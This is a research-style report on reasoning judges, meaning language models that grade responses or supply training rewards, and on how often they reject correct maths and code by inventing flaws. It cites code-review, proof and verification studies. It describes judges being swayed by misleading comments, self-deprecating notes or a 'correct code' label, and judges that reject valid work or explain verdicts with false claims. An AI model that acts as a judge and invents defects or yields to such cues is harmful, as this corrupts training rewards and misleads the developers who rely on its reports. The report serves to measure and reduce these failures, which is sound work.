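# Reasoning judges that invent errors in correct responses

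## What a reasoning judge is and what counts as an invented flaw

A judge is a language model that assesses a response, usually one from another model. A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before it gives its verdict. Developers use judges to score benchmarks, choose between candidate answers and review code. They also use them to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to produce the ones that score well. Some papers call these models verifiers, critics or generative reward models.

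Judges accept some wrong responses and reject some correct ones. When a judge rejects a correct response, it sometimes describes a specific error, often at length and with confidence, that the response does not contain. Such an error is an invented flaw. Many papers use the word "hallucinated" instead, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses the term "fabricated objections". A person who reads such an objection can check it and dismiss it, but in training nobody reads it and the correct response is penalized.

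### From response to reward

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The policy receives a problem and writes a response. The judge then receives both, usually without a reference solution, and writes an analysis that ends with a verdict in a fixed format. A short program converts the verdict into a number, which is the reward. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, write the judge as a function V(x, r) of a problem x and a response r, which equals 1 if the judge accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it.

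In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale to train a model that writes mathematical proofs. Their judge summarises the issues in a proof and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap. The proof writer receives only the score as its reward, not the list of issues, so a zero for an imaginary gap trains the model in the same way as a zero for a real one.

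In *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, V, Rathee and Anand (2025) call a learned grader discriminative if it returns only a score and generative if it writes a critique. A discriminative grader can reject a correct response, but it cannot invent a flaw, because its output doesn't describe one.

A developer has less need of a judge when a problem has a numerical answer to compare against or a program comes with tests to run. A proof has no final answer to check. Shao and colleagues add that even where an answer exists, a model can reach it through flawed logic or lucky errors, so a matching answer is weak evidence of good reasoning. Elasky and colleagues mention creative writing and the design of scientific experiments as areas where training relies on human labels or ratings by language models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM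 Post-Training* (2026) sets out the case for using reasoning models as judges, which is that developers can at least use more computation for supervision when nothing can check the output directly.

Judges are most useful where no answer key exists, but without a key it is hard to show that a flaw is invented. Most measurements therefore come from mathematics and code, where researchers have a key and withhold it from the judge.

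### A correct answer and a false objection

Zhou and colleagues include an example from MATH-500, a test set of competition problems. Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls, one each of blue, green, orange, red and violet. Alice draws a ball at random and puts it into Bob's bag. Bob then draws a ball at random from his bag and puts it into Alice's. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.

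After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, two of which are the same colour. The bags end up with the same contents if and only if he draws one of those two. The probability is therefore 2/6, or 1/3, which is the answer the assessed model gave.

The judge was GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The first steps of its analysis are correct. Bob chooses among six balls, he has to return the colour Alice moved, and two of the six balls qualify. The judge then marks 1/3 as incorrect and gives 1/5 as the right answer, on the ground that Bob must return the specific ball that came from Alice. This objection is wrong, though it resembles a subtle point that a careful marker would catch. If Alice moved a red ball and Bob sends back his own red one, both bags again hold one ball of each colour. The objection also doesn't support the answer of 1/5, since the chance of picking one specific ball out of six is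 1/6.

Zhou and colleagues observed that judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the response with their own solution. When that solution is wrong, a correct response looks wrong by comparison. Newer models would probably not get the problem about two bags of balls wrong, but they make similar mistakes on harder material. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had twelve models review hardware modules written in Verilog, and the models rejected some correct modules because they misapplied rules of the language, such as those for how many bits an expression has.

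### Four things that look like an invented flaw

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one component proposes errors in a solution and another sorts each proposal as not real, minor or substantial. A proposal is not real if the error does not hold, minor if the error holds but leaves the solution valid, and substantial if the error invalidates the solution. An invented flaw is a claim that is "not real" in this sense. The line between minor and substantial depends on the task; Nie and colleagues remark that an error nobody minds in a proof sketch could cause a severe accident in production.

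A results table, though, shows only that the judge rejected a response that the dataset marks as correct. An invented flaw is one of several possible causes.

A solution can have a real gap in its reasoning and still reach the right answer. Zhou and colleagues, like most who work with answer keys, count a response as correct when its final answer matches the key, so a judge that rejects a solution because of a real gap is recorded as making a mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, point out that whether the rejection is a mistake depends on what the designer wants to reward. If the aim is valid reasoning, accepting the solution would be the mistake.

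Style complaints are easier to recognise, at least in principle. The judge objects to a name, a layout or an old-fashioned construct in code that works. Mahmud found that models rejected legal SystemVerilog constructs, apparently because of a preference for the older language, Verilog. A preference can become an invented flaw when the judge presents it as a requirement. For example, a judge may prefer a different reset for a register, but if it says the specification requires one, that is a claim about the document and can be false. Mahmud found such invented requirements too, and they also appear in tests on ordinary software.

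Answer keys can be wrong, and a judge that objects to an answer matching a wrong key is right. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an audit of a benchmark of medical calculations. In one item, the original labelling seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, faulty code counted one part of a coma score twice, and a third applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. In Mahmud's benchmark, the only module that all twelve models failed had a specification that did not match its reference design.

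Some answer keys are merely debatable. Another case printed by Zhou and colleagues gives the premises that platypuses are mammals and have no teeth, then asks whether it follows that platypuses are reptiles. The key is "Uncertain", since no premise rules out a mammal being a reptile. The judge, the open model Qwen2.5-72B, gave "No" as the correct answer. That is an error under the conventions of formal logic, but many readers would agree with the judge, so "invented" seems too strong a word.

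The last look-alike involves no judge. A rule-based checker is a program that compares the final answer with the key, and it often rejects an equivalent answer. In one example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the key is 448/15625 and the response is 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but the checker marked it wrong because it was not written as a fraction. *TinyV* (2025) lists cases such as "f(x) = 2 x" against "f(x)=2x". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on a dataset with varied answer formats. They accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers, though nearly everything they accepted was correct. Papers use "false negatives" for both these failures and a judge's false objections, but the causes are unrelated, so the rate of one can't be used to estimate the other.

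### A verdict can be wrong while the claim is true

A judge can reject a correct response without inventing a flaw, or claim a flaw that isn't there and still accept the response. Counting only verdicts therefore doesn't show how many flaws a judge invented.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, separated invented defects from real ones. They had three Claude 5.5 models, each at three settings of reasoning effort, review 90 proposed patches to Django, a framework for building websites. Of these, 35 were correct. Across the nine combinations of model and effort, the reviewers rejected a correct patch 27 times, and only one of those rejections claimed a defect that does not occur. Eighteen identified a real defect that the project's official fix also has, and five identified a real defect outside what the issue asked for.

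So the verdicts were wrong according to the labels, but nearly all the claims were true. The numbers are small, and language models classified the claims without human validation. A plausible reason invention was so rare here is that these reviewers could check their claims by running the code, which a judge that can only read cannot do. Of all 232 rejections, including the correct ones, 216 came with a concrete input and its output or a command and its result.

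Mahmud documents the opposite combination, a correct verdict explained by an invented flaw, which counts as a success when only verdicts are scored. Models correctly called a faulty module buggy 1,309 times. A panel of language models judged that 50 of the explanations asserted a defect that does not exist, and a human check confirmed 48 of the 50. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with a faulty reset, but they blamed a legal construct and never mentioned the reset.

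The way developers train judges can fail to discourage invented flaws. Shao and colleagues at first rewarded their judge for how close its score came to an expert's, using the formula 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is the judge's score and s the expert's. On a flawed proof, the judge could earn the full reward by giving the right score, even if the issues it cited did not exist. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) criticises the wider practice of rewarding correct outcomes and expecting sound critiques to follow. Shao and colleagues responded with meta-verification, a second check of whether the issues a judge reports exist and whether they justify its score.

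A judge's claims sometimes contradict its verdict. When Mahmud's format put the verdict before the reason, the judge gave one verdict and then argued for the opposite in 15 responses. Shen and colleagues found 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, and 111 of them had described the defect that made the patch wrong.

### The two error rates

Two numbers summarise how often a judge's verdicts go wrong:

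False rejection rate = P(judge rejects | response is correct) = correct responses rejected ÷ all correct responses

False acceptance rate = P(judge accepts | response is incorrect) = incorrect responses accepted ÷ all incorrect responses

The vertical bar means "given that". Zhou and colleagues report the true positive rate, which is 1 minus the false rejection rate, and the true negative rate, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate.

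The papers use "false positive" in opposite senses, so its meaning is worth checking in each one. Gupta and Joshi, and Shao and colleagues, use it for a wrong response that the judge accepts. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, likewise use it for buggy code that passes, and use "false negative" for correct code that a model rejects. Mahmud, also writing about code review in 2026, treats "buggy" as the positive class, so a false positive there is a correct module that is rejected.

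*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) defines the "false-positive rate" differently, as the share of a reviewer's flags on clean scientific papers that a panel judges clearly false. Because it measures claims, it is closer to a rate of invented flaws than any definition above. But it can mislead because it divides by the number of flags. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's false flags on a set of machine learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

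The denominator also matters in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards*, which reports 81 false negatives (16.2%) and 168 false positives (33.6%) for a language-model judge on 500 items. Both percentages are shares of all 500 items. The judge accepted 168 incorrect responses, so at most 332 responses were correct, and the false rejection rate as defined above is at least 81/332, or 24%. By the same reasoning, the false acceptance rate is at least 168/419, or 40%.

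### Why a better policy makes the rejections worse

The share of a judge's rejections that are wrongful depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the proportion of responses that are correct.

If a judge with a false rejection rate of 20% and a false acceptance rate of 5% grades 1,000 responses, 500 of which are correct, it rejects 100 correct responses and 475 incorrect ones. If 900 are correct, it rejects 180 correct responses and 95 incorrect ones.

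| Correct responses out of 1,000 | Wrongful rejections | Rightful rejections | Wrongful share of all rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 855 | 2% |
| 500 | 100 | 475 | 17% |
| 900 | 180 | 95 | 65% |

In general, with p for the share of correct responses, FRR for the false rejection rate and FAR for the false acceptance rate:

Wrongful share = p × FRR ÷ [p × FRR + (1 − p) × (1 − FAR)]

The judge is the same in every row, and only the policy improves. With these two error rates, most rejections are wrong once about 83% of the responses are correct. A judge that looked fine at the start of training can therefore give mostly mistaken penalties near the end without having become any worse. By contrast, valid solutions are rare in the research problems that interest Nie and colleagues, so almost every rejection is deserved, but rejecting one of the few valid solutions may mean losing a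 discovery.

The example holds the two rates fixed, but a real judge's rates change with the model it is judging. Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Stronger models make errors that are harder to see, so judges make fewer rightful rejections, which further raises the wrongful share of rejections. Judges also recognised the correct solutions of stronger models slightly more often, which lowers that share. One would have to measure the net effect for a particular judge and policy.

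### GRPO and the advantage

How much a wrongful rejection matters depends on what the training method does with the reward. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues used for both their judge and their proof writer. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same problem, and each response i receives a reward r_i. GRPO then computes the response's advantage, A_i, by comparing that reward with the rest of the group:

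A_i = (r_i − mean of r_1, …, r_G) ÷ (standard deviation of r_1, …, r_G)

In practice the denominator includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. Training makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Under GRPO, rejecting a correct response can do more than withhold reward. If the judge accepts any other response in the group, the rejected one scores below the group's mean and gets a negative advantage, so training pushes the policy away from a correct answer. If the judge rejects the whole group, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Elasky and colleagues therefore understate the harm when they argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one "only" withholds reward.

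## Tests on matched pairs of correct and faulty code

Short programs are convenient for measuring false rejections because researchers can run them to see which ones work, then show the judge only the task description and the code. Researchers also need faulty programs, because a judge that accepts everything has a false rejection rate of zero. If every task has both a correct and a faulty program, neither error rate can look better just because its tasks were easier.

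Jin and Chen assembled over 700 such pairs for *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* The tasks are small Python functions from the public benchmarks HumanEval (164 tasks), MBPP (a little over 500) and QuixBugs (40). Each has an English description, a reference solution and a version with a bug, such as a wrong operator, a wrong value or a missing step. The judges were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

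Each judge assessed every program under three prompts. One called for only a yes or no on whether the code meets the requirement. Another also called for a short explanation. The longest called for a yes or no, an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected version of the code.

### What happened when the judge had to explain

The table gives the results for HumanEval. Each cell shows the false rejection rate and then the false acceptance rate, in per cent.

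| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

GPT-4o's verdicts changed the most. When asked only for a verdict, it rejected 43 of the 164 correct programs and accepted 4 of the faulty ones. When it also had to explain its verdict, it rejected 96 correct programs, an increase of 53, and accepted no faulty ones. When it had to propose a fix as well, it rejected 120 correct programs.

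The rates on MBPP are even higher. GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 74.1% and then 87.9%, and every model rejected at least a third of the correct programs under every prompt.

Jin and Chen conclude that more detailed prompts, especially those requiring explanations and fixes, lead to more misjudgments. Their results support this for fixes but not really for explanations. The longest prompt, which also asked for a fix, produced more false rejections than the verdict-only prompt in all 15 comparisons (five judges on three benchmarks). Adding only an explanation raised false rejections in 8 comparisons, lowered them in 6 and made no difference in 1. Mistral is the clearest exception. When it had to explain, its false rejections fell on all three benchmarks, by 13 points on MBPP, but its false acceptances on HumanEval more than doubled. Gemini's rates hardly changed.

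Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. The paper reports results for the longest prompt twice, once in its main results and once as the baseline for a later experiment, and the figures don't agree, probably because the later experiment was a separate run. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval is 73.2% in one place and 70.7% in the other. Claude's is 36.0% and then 46.0%, and Gemini's is 34.1% and then 25.0%. Since two measurements of the same thing can differ by ten points, Gemini's drop of two points with an explanation is noise, but GPT-4o's rise of 32 points is too large to dismiss that way.

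### The verdict came first

In all three prompts, the judge gives its verdict before its explanation. A language model writes its output in order, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict. Four of the five models also have no separate reasoning phase for working through the code beforehand. The instructions themselves must therefore have changed GPT-4o's verdicts.

One plausible explanation is that the instructions hint at the answer. The longest prompt gives detailed steps to follow after a "no", including citing particular lines and rewriting the code, but none to follow after a "yes". A model could infer from this that "no" is the expected answer. Jin and Chen consider a similar explanation, that a more detailed prompt may signal a stricter standard of review. They tried only one wording of each prompt, so their tests can't show how much the results depend on the phrasing.

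These judges therefore aren't reasoning judges in this report's sense, and the study doesn't show that reasoning before a verdict causes false rejections. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), contains some evidence for the opposite. They tested two prompts that put the analysis before the verdict. In the first, the judge lists the obligations in the task description and audits the code against each. In the second, it summarises what the program should do, separately describes what the code does, and compares the two. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of correct HumanEval programs with a bare verdict, 72.0% with the audit and 85.4% with the comparison. Across three models and three benchmarks, 14 of the 18 results were better than with the bare verdict, 3 were worse and 1 was the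 same. One of the declines was large, with GPT-4o's acceptance of correct MBPP programs falling from 63.7% to 48.3% under the audit.

The 2025 paper used only correct programs, so a prompt that made the judge more lenient about everything would produce the same improvement. The new prompts also changed the order and dropped the request for a fix, so it is unclear which change caused the improvement.

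The two papers also report different false rejection rates on HumanEval when the judge is asked only for a verdict. GPT-4o's rate is 47.6% in the 2025 paper and 26.2% in the 2026 one, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's is 40.9% and 25.6%. On MBPP the papers agree to within about a percentage point for both models, which suggests that the HumanEval gap comes from a change in how the programs reached the judge. The 2026 study took its HumanEval programs from a repackaged version of the benchmark.

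### What the judges objected to

Since the rejected programs are correct, no true bug exists to compare the judge's complaint with. Jin and Chen instead sorted 4,190 wrongful rejections from the 2026 study by the main reason the judge gave. They used twelve categories, and four of them cover 87% of the cases:

| Category | Share | What the judge claims |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step |
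| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code violates a rule that the description doesn't contain |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The code is off by one, or uses < where it needs ≤ |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code breaks a rule that the judge has misunderstood |

The other eight categories share the remaining 13%. They are far-fetched edge cases, assumptions about input types, imagined crashes, complaints about speed, complaints about style, worries about rounding, vague objections and a catch-all for the rest. Style and speed together account for little, so the judges were mostly claiming that working code doesn't work.

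The label "logic error" is too broad to explain much. Jin and Chen note that these objections often come without a counterexample, meaning an input for which the program would give the wrong output. In an older study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues labelled by hand 15 wrongful rejections from each of eight judges. The most common cause, at 33%, was what they call hallucination, where the judge criticised statements that weren't in the function or complained that the code lacked something it plainly had. In another 19%, the judge misunderstood a statement that was there. Most of those judges were small models that could barely do the task, so the percentages may not carry over to better ones, but the labels still distinguish inventing code from misreading it.

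A small example shows how these categories work and where they blur. Jin and Chen print a faulty version of a function that counts the digits of a number. Its loop ends when the remaining number is 12, where it should end at 0. A correct version can look like this:

```python
def count_digits(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 0:
        n = n // 10
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down, so each pass through the loop removes the last digit. For 123, n becomes 12, then 1, then 0, and the function returns 3.

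A judge might reject this function by claiming that the loop stops too early and misses the first digit. The trace for 123 shows that this flaw is invented, and it would be a boundary error in the taxonomy. A judge that demands an error message for inputs that aren't numbers has added a requirement. But a judge could also object, correctly, that the function returns 0 for the number 0, which has one digit, or that it never finishes for a negative number, because Python keeps rounding −1 // 10 down to −1. The three test inputs that appear in the paper are all large positive numbers, so tests like these wouldn't reveal either problem. The study would count a rejection on either ground as false and probably file it under far-fetched edge cases.

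It is not known how many of the 4,190 objections are of this kind. Logic and boundary errors, 61% of the total, are claims about what the code does, and most of them should be false if the code passes decent tests. Added requirements and misread specifications make up another 26%. These are claims about what the description means, and the judge's reading is sometimes defensible. The error rates and benchmark sizes imply that about three quarters of the wrongful rejections came from MBPP, where the description is often a single sentence. A sentence like "count the digits in a given number" doesn't specify how to handle negative numbers. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a reference solution may implement only one of several behaviours that fit the description, and that a judge may be marked wrong for preferring another.

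### Explanations that don't fit the verdict

Because the judges gave their verdicts before explaining them, the explanations sometimes contradicted the verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation was consistent with its verdict, without judging the code. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews. In 93% of them, or about 57, the verdict was "no" but the explanation described the code as correct. The model seems to have rejected the program, then gone through it and found nothing wrong. A judge that reasoned first might well have accepted the code in these cases.

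These cases are rare, though. GPT-4o wrongly rejected correct programs nearly 1,100 times under the two prompts that required an explanation, so at most about one in twenty of those rejections came with an explanation that defended the code. GPT-4o nearly always gave a reason for its rejection. Gemini and the two open models usually contradicted themselves in the opposite way, by accepting the code and then describing a defect in it. Gemini did this in 88% of its 147 contradictions.

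The explanations are also unreliable when the verdict is right. For the faulty programs that the judges correctly rejected under the longest prompt, Jin and Chen compared the explanation with the known bug. GPT-4o described the symptom correctly in at least 94% of cases on each benchmark, though "it gives the wrong output" is usually enough to count as correct. It named the right type of bug in only 58% to 71% of cases. Across all the judges, the explanations matched the bug 81% of the time when a piece of logic was missing, but when the code contained something superfluous, most of them gave a different type of bug. The judges may tend to report that something is missing whatever the actual problem, which would also produce many "logic errors" in programs where nothing is missing.

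### Using the judge's own fix as a test

A judge that rejects a program and rewrites it has made a claim that a computer can check. If the rewritten program behaves exactly like the original, the original didn't have the defect. Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea. It applies only when the judge has rejected a program and supplied a fix. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description, and then decides as follows:

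| Original program | Judge's fix | Interpretation | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | The fix was unnecessary | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke working code | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repaired a real defect | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests or the fix may be wrong | Use only the benchmark's tests and let the judge try again, up to twice; reject if still unresolved |

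With the filter, the average false rejection rate of the five judges fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Average false acceptances barely changed on MBPP and rose only slightly on the other two, from 3.7% to 4.6% on HumanEval and from 14.5% to 16.5% on QuixBugs, whose tests are often shallow and let some bugs through. Gemini's false acceptances fell from 7.8% to 6.4% on HumanEval, even though the filter can only turn rejections into acceptances and so can't reduce them. The before and after figures probably come from different runs, so the exact gains deserve some caution.

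A bigger problem is that the filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which also determine whether a program counts as correct. Anyone who has those tests can run them instead of using a judge, and the false rejection rate will be zero by definition. The filter's results are therefore weak evidence that a similar remedy would work on tasks without tests, where developers need judges most. Comparing the original with the fix on freshly generated inputs could carry over to those tasks, but Jin and Chen don't report how well that works alone.

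The filter is more useful as a diagnosis. It shows that running the code did not support most of the objections. Some of the remaining objections may have been justified. In the digit-counting example, if the judge's fix handled the number 0 and one of GPT-4o's extra tests included it, the original would fail and the fix would pass. The filter would keep the rejection, and the benchmark would still score it as a mistake.

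### Comments and variable names that change the verdict

The clearest evidence that judges object to things other than the code's behaviour comes from pairs of programs that behave identically. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem. They removed all comments and then made superficial changes, such as adding a comment, renaming variables or inserting a function that the program never uses. Any difference in the verdict must come from these changes or from random variation between runs.

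Misleading comments, two or three lines that misdescribed what the program did, caused the largest increase in false rejections of correct code. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on correct Java programs rose from 13.5% to 40.2%, and its rate in the other languages in the main results rose by 22 to 26 points. These rejections were errors because the question was whether the code solved the problem, and it still did, though one could partly defend the judge because a false comment is a fault that a human reviewer would want removed.

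Adding a comment such as "I'm new to coding" doesn't change what the code does, but it raised GPT-4o's false rejections by 4 to 6 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9 to 19. Putting the words "correct code" at the top cut Llama 3.1 70B's false rejections of Python programs from 51% to 17%, but raised its false acceptances from about 17% to 42%. Replacing variable names with 24 random letters usually made judges more lenient, which a human reader would not expect.

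Moon and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 2.0 Flash judges Python programs better if it first writes test cases. With test cases, the misleading comments lowered its accuracy on correct code by only 3 points, down from 11. But even without misleading comments, its false rejection rate rose from 20% to 36%. This is probably because the judge has to work out the expected and actual results without running the code, and each extra test is another chance to get one wrong.

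Judges can also reject code they had accepted once it is rewritten in an equivalent form. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct programs that both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo had accepted and rewrote each one without changing its behavior, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or swapping two independent lines. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java programs and 36% of the Python ones, so its earlier acceptance of those programs can't have rested on a firm understanding of the code.

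The same experiment casts some doubt on tests that use planted bugs. When Crupi and colleagues inserted a random bug into the accepted programs, both models caught at least 88% of them. Yet GPT-4 Turbo missed half of the incorrect Java programs in their main dataset, where the bugs were not planted. Planted bugs seem easier to spot than the ones that programmers and models produce naturally. The low false acceptance rates in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* may therefore understate how often judges accept code with natural bugs.

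Using human reference solutions may distort the false rejection rate. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java solutions, all of which pass their tests, but only 28% of all correct Java programs, most of which came from models. Part of the gap must come from difficulty, since models produce correct code mainly for the easier tasks. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code also looks less natural to a model. During policy training, a judge evaluates only the policy's code, so rates measured on human solutions could overstate how often it would reject correct code.

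### Newer models

Nearly all the judges discussed so far date from early 2025 or before. In tests from 2026, newer models made far fewer false rejections, although none of these tests exactly repeats Jin and Chen's design.

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, gave 14 models 500 verification tasks on C programs. Each task names one property, such as "the program always terminates" or "no calculation overflows", and formal verification tools had established whether it holds. The programs aren't matched pairs, but half satisfy their property and half violate it, and the two groups are similar in length. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly reported a violation in 1.7% of the programs that satisfied their property, and missed 8.0% of the real violations. Across all models, missed violations outnumbered false alarms by 7.2 to 1.

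Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both this study and that of Jin and Chen, so the results can be roughly compared. It rejected 26% to 36% of the correct HumanEval programs and 56% to 62% of those from MBPP, but only 5.1% of the correct C programs, which are longer and harder to analyse. So a lack of ability can't be the main reason it rejects correct, simple Python functions. The C tasks differ in two ways that probably matter. The model works through the code before it answers, and the instructions define the property precisely and tell it to ignore all other problems, which leaves little room for it to add a requirement. Because the C tasks have both differences, the comparison can't show which matters more.

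The false alarms that remained were mostly errors of analysis. Bayer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, one of the 14 models that made these mistakes, sort 148 of them. In 49%, faulty reasoning led the model to a bug that doesn't exist, in 26% it flagged an operation that is technically safe, and in 19% it misunderstood the property. Only 5% were labelled fabricated bugs, but the bugs derived through faulty reasoning don't exist either, so about half of the false alarms were invented flaws.

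In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex wrote formal specifications from informal descriptions of contest problems and then judged them. A formal specification states precisely what a program must do, in a form that a computer can check. The model rejected 26 of the 336 specifications that passed the benchmark's checks and accepted 49 of the 191 that failed.

The Django patch reviews in the study by Shen and colleagues fit the same pattern, and nearly all the objections in them turned out to be true. The three Claude 5.5 models rejected few of the correct patches but accepted more than half of the wrong ones, which were chosen to look plausible. Of the 293 problems the reviewers raised in their rejections, 129 were alleged logic defects, so a complaint about logic does not by itself suggest that a judge invented the error.

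| Judge | Material | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | C programs (Bayer and colleagues) | 5.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | C programs (Bayer and colleagues) | 1.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Formal specifications (*Verus-SpecGym*) | 7.7% | 25.7% |
| Three Claude 5.5 models | Django patches (Shen and colleagues) | 8.6% | 58.6% |

In every row, the judge is more likely to accept faulty work than to reject correct work, the reverse of what Jin and Chen found on HumanEval and MBPP. The rows can't be used to rank the models because the test materials differ too much. A false rejection rate of 8% still matters in training, where the policy may produce mostly correct code and the judge makes many thousands of judgments.

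Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison between an older and a newer judge in *Solver to System*. They collected 32 programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow, and made a corrupted copy of each that still runs but gets the physics wrong. In one condition, they replaced the comments with ones from a program for a different kind of equation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, then accepted only 25% of the valid programs, even after it had the chance to run them. The comments hardly affected Gemini 3.7 Flash, and with high reasoning it judged 93% of the programs correctly just by reading them. When it correctly identified a corrupted program, its explanation included a false claim about the code in 3% to 5% of cases, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with high reasoning.

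Reasoning alone doesn't guarantee this kind of reliability. In another experiment, Berman and colleagues showed eight open models, all with reasoning enabled, four accounts of one physical system: the code, the equations, a description in words and a table of numerical results. The models had to say whether the four agreed and, if not, which one differed. When all four agreed, the models still reported a disagreement 47% of the time. That rate rose only to 63% when the code was corrupted.

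## Tests on maths and factual answers with a known key

In mathematics, an answer key replaces the tests that researchers use for code. Most of the maths judges below write their analysis before the verdict, unlike Jin and Chen's code judges.

Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another. One was GPT-4o and the others were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used 2,347 mathematics problems (from school word problems to olympiad questions), 1,196 multiple-choice questions on college subjects, and 901 multiple-choice problems that call for careful reasoning about a text or graduate-level science. Every model answered every problem 64 times. The judges saw eight responses from each set of 64, four correct and four incorrect where the model had produced enough of both, and did not see the answer key.

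The study measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all the models on it. As problems got harder, the judges accepted a smaller share of the correct responses, but their success at rejecting incorrect ones showed no clear trend. Both findings held in all three subject areas and across model families. The drop in accepting correct responses also appeared in reasoning models and in Qwen3-235B, which is several times larger than the other open models.

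The average false rejection rates were below 30% for most pairs of judge and writer, and they approached zero for the strongest writers. These averages leave out the hard problems because, to compare writers fairly, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every model, including the smallest at 2 billion parameters, had solved at least once in 64 attempts. Under GRPO the policy learns most from problems it solves only some of the time, so the rates on hard problems matter more for training than the averages do.

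### How a wrong solution becomes a wrong verdict

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the judge's habit of comparing the response with its own solution, which is wrong more often on harder problems. The same habit led to the false objection about the bags of balls.

A simple calculation shows why this habit would harm correct responses much more than it helps incorrect ones. Suppose a judge solves a problem with probability s and rejects every response whose answer differs from its own. It then rejects a correct response whenever its own answer is wrong:

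False rejection rate = 1 − s

It accepts an incorrect response only if it has arrived at the same wrong answer. If m is the probability that two wrong answers coincide:

False acceptance rate = (1 − s) × m

If m is 0.1 and s falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the false rejection rate rises from 10% to 50%, but the false acceptance rate rises only from 1% to 5%. Real judges accept many more incorrect responses than this, presumably because they also read the solution and find it convincing. Still, the calculation fits the finding that difficulty affects the false rejection rate but not the false acceptance rate.

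To see how often the habit was to blame, Zhou and colleagues had a language model search the judges' analyses for mistakes in solving the problem. It found mistakes in only 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, and in an even smaller share on easier ones. Even these mistakes may not have caused the rejections. To find out, we would need to know how often judges make the same mistakes and still accept the response.

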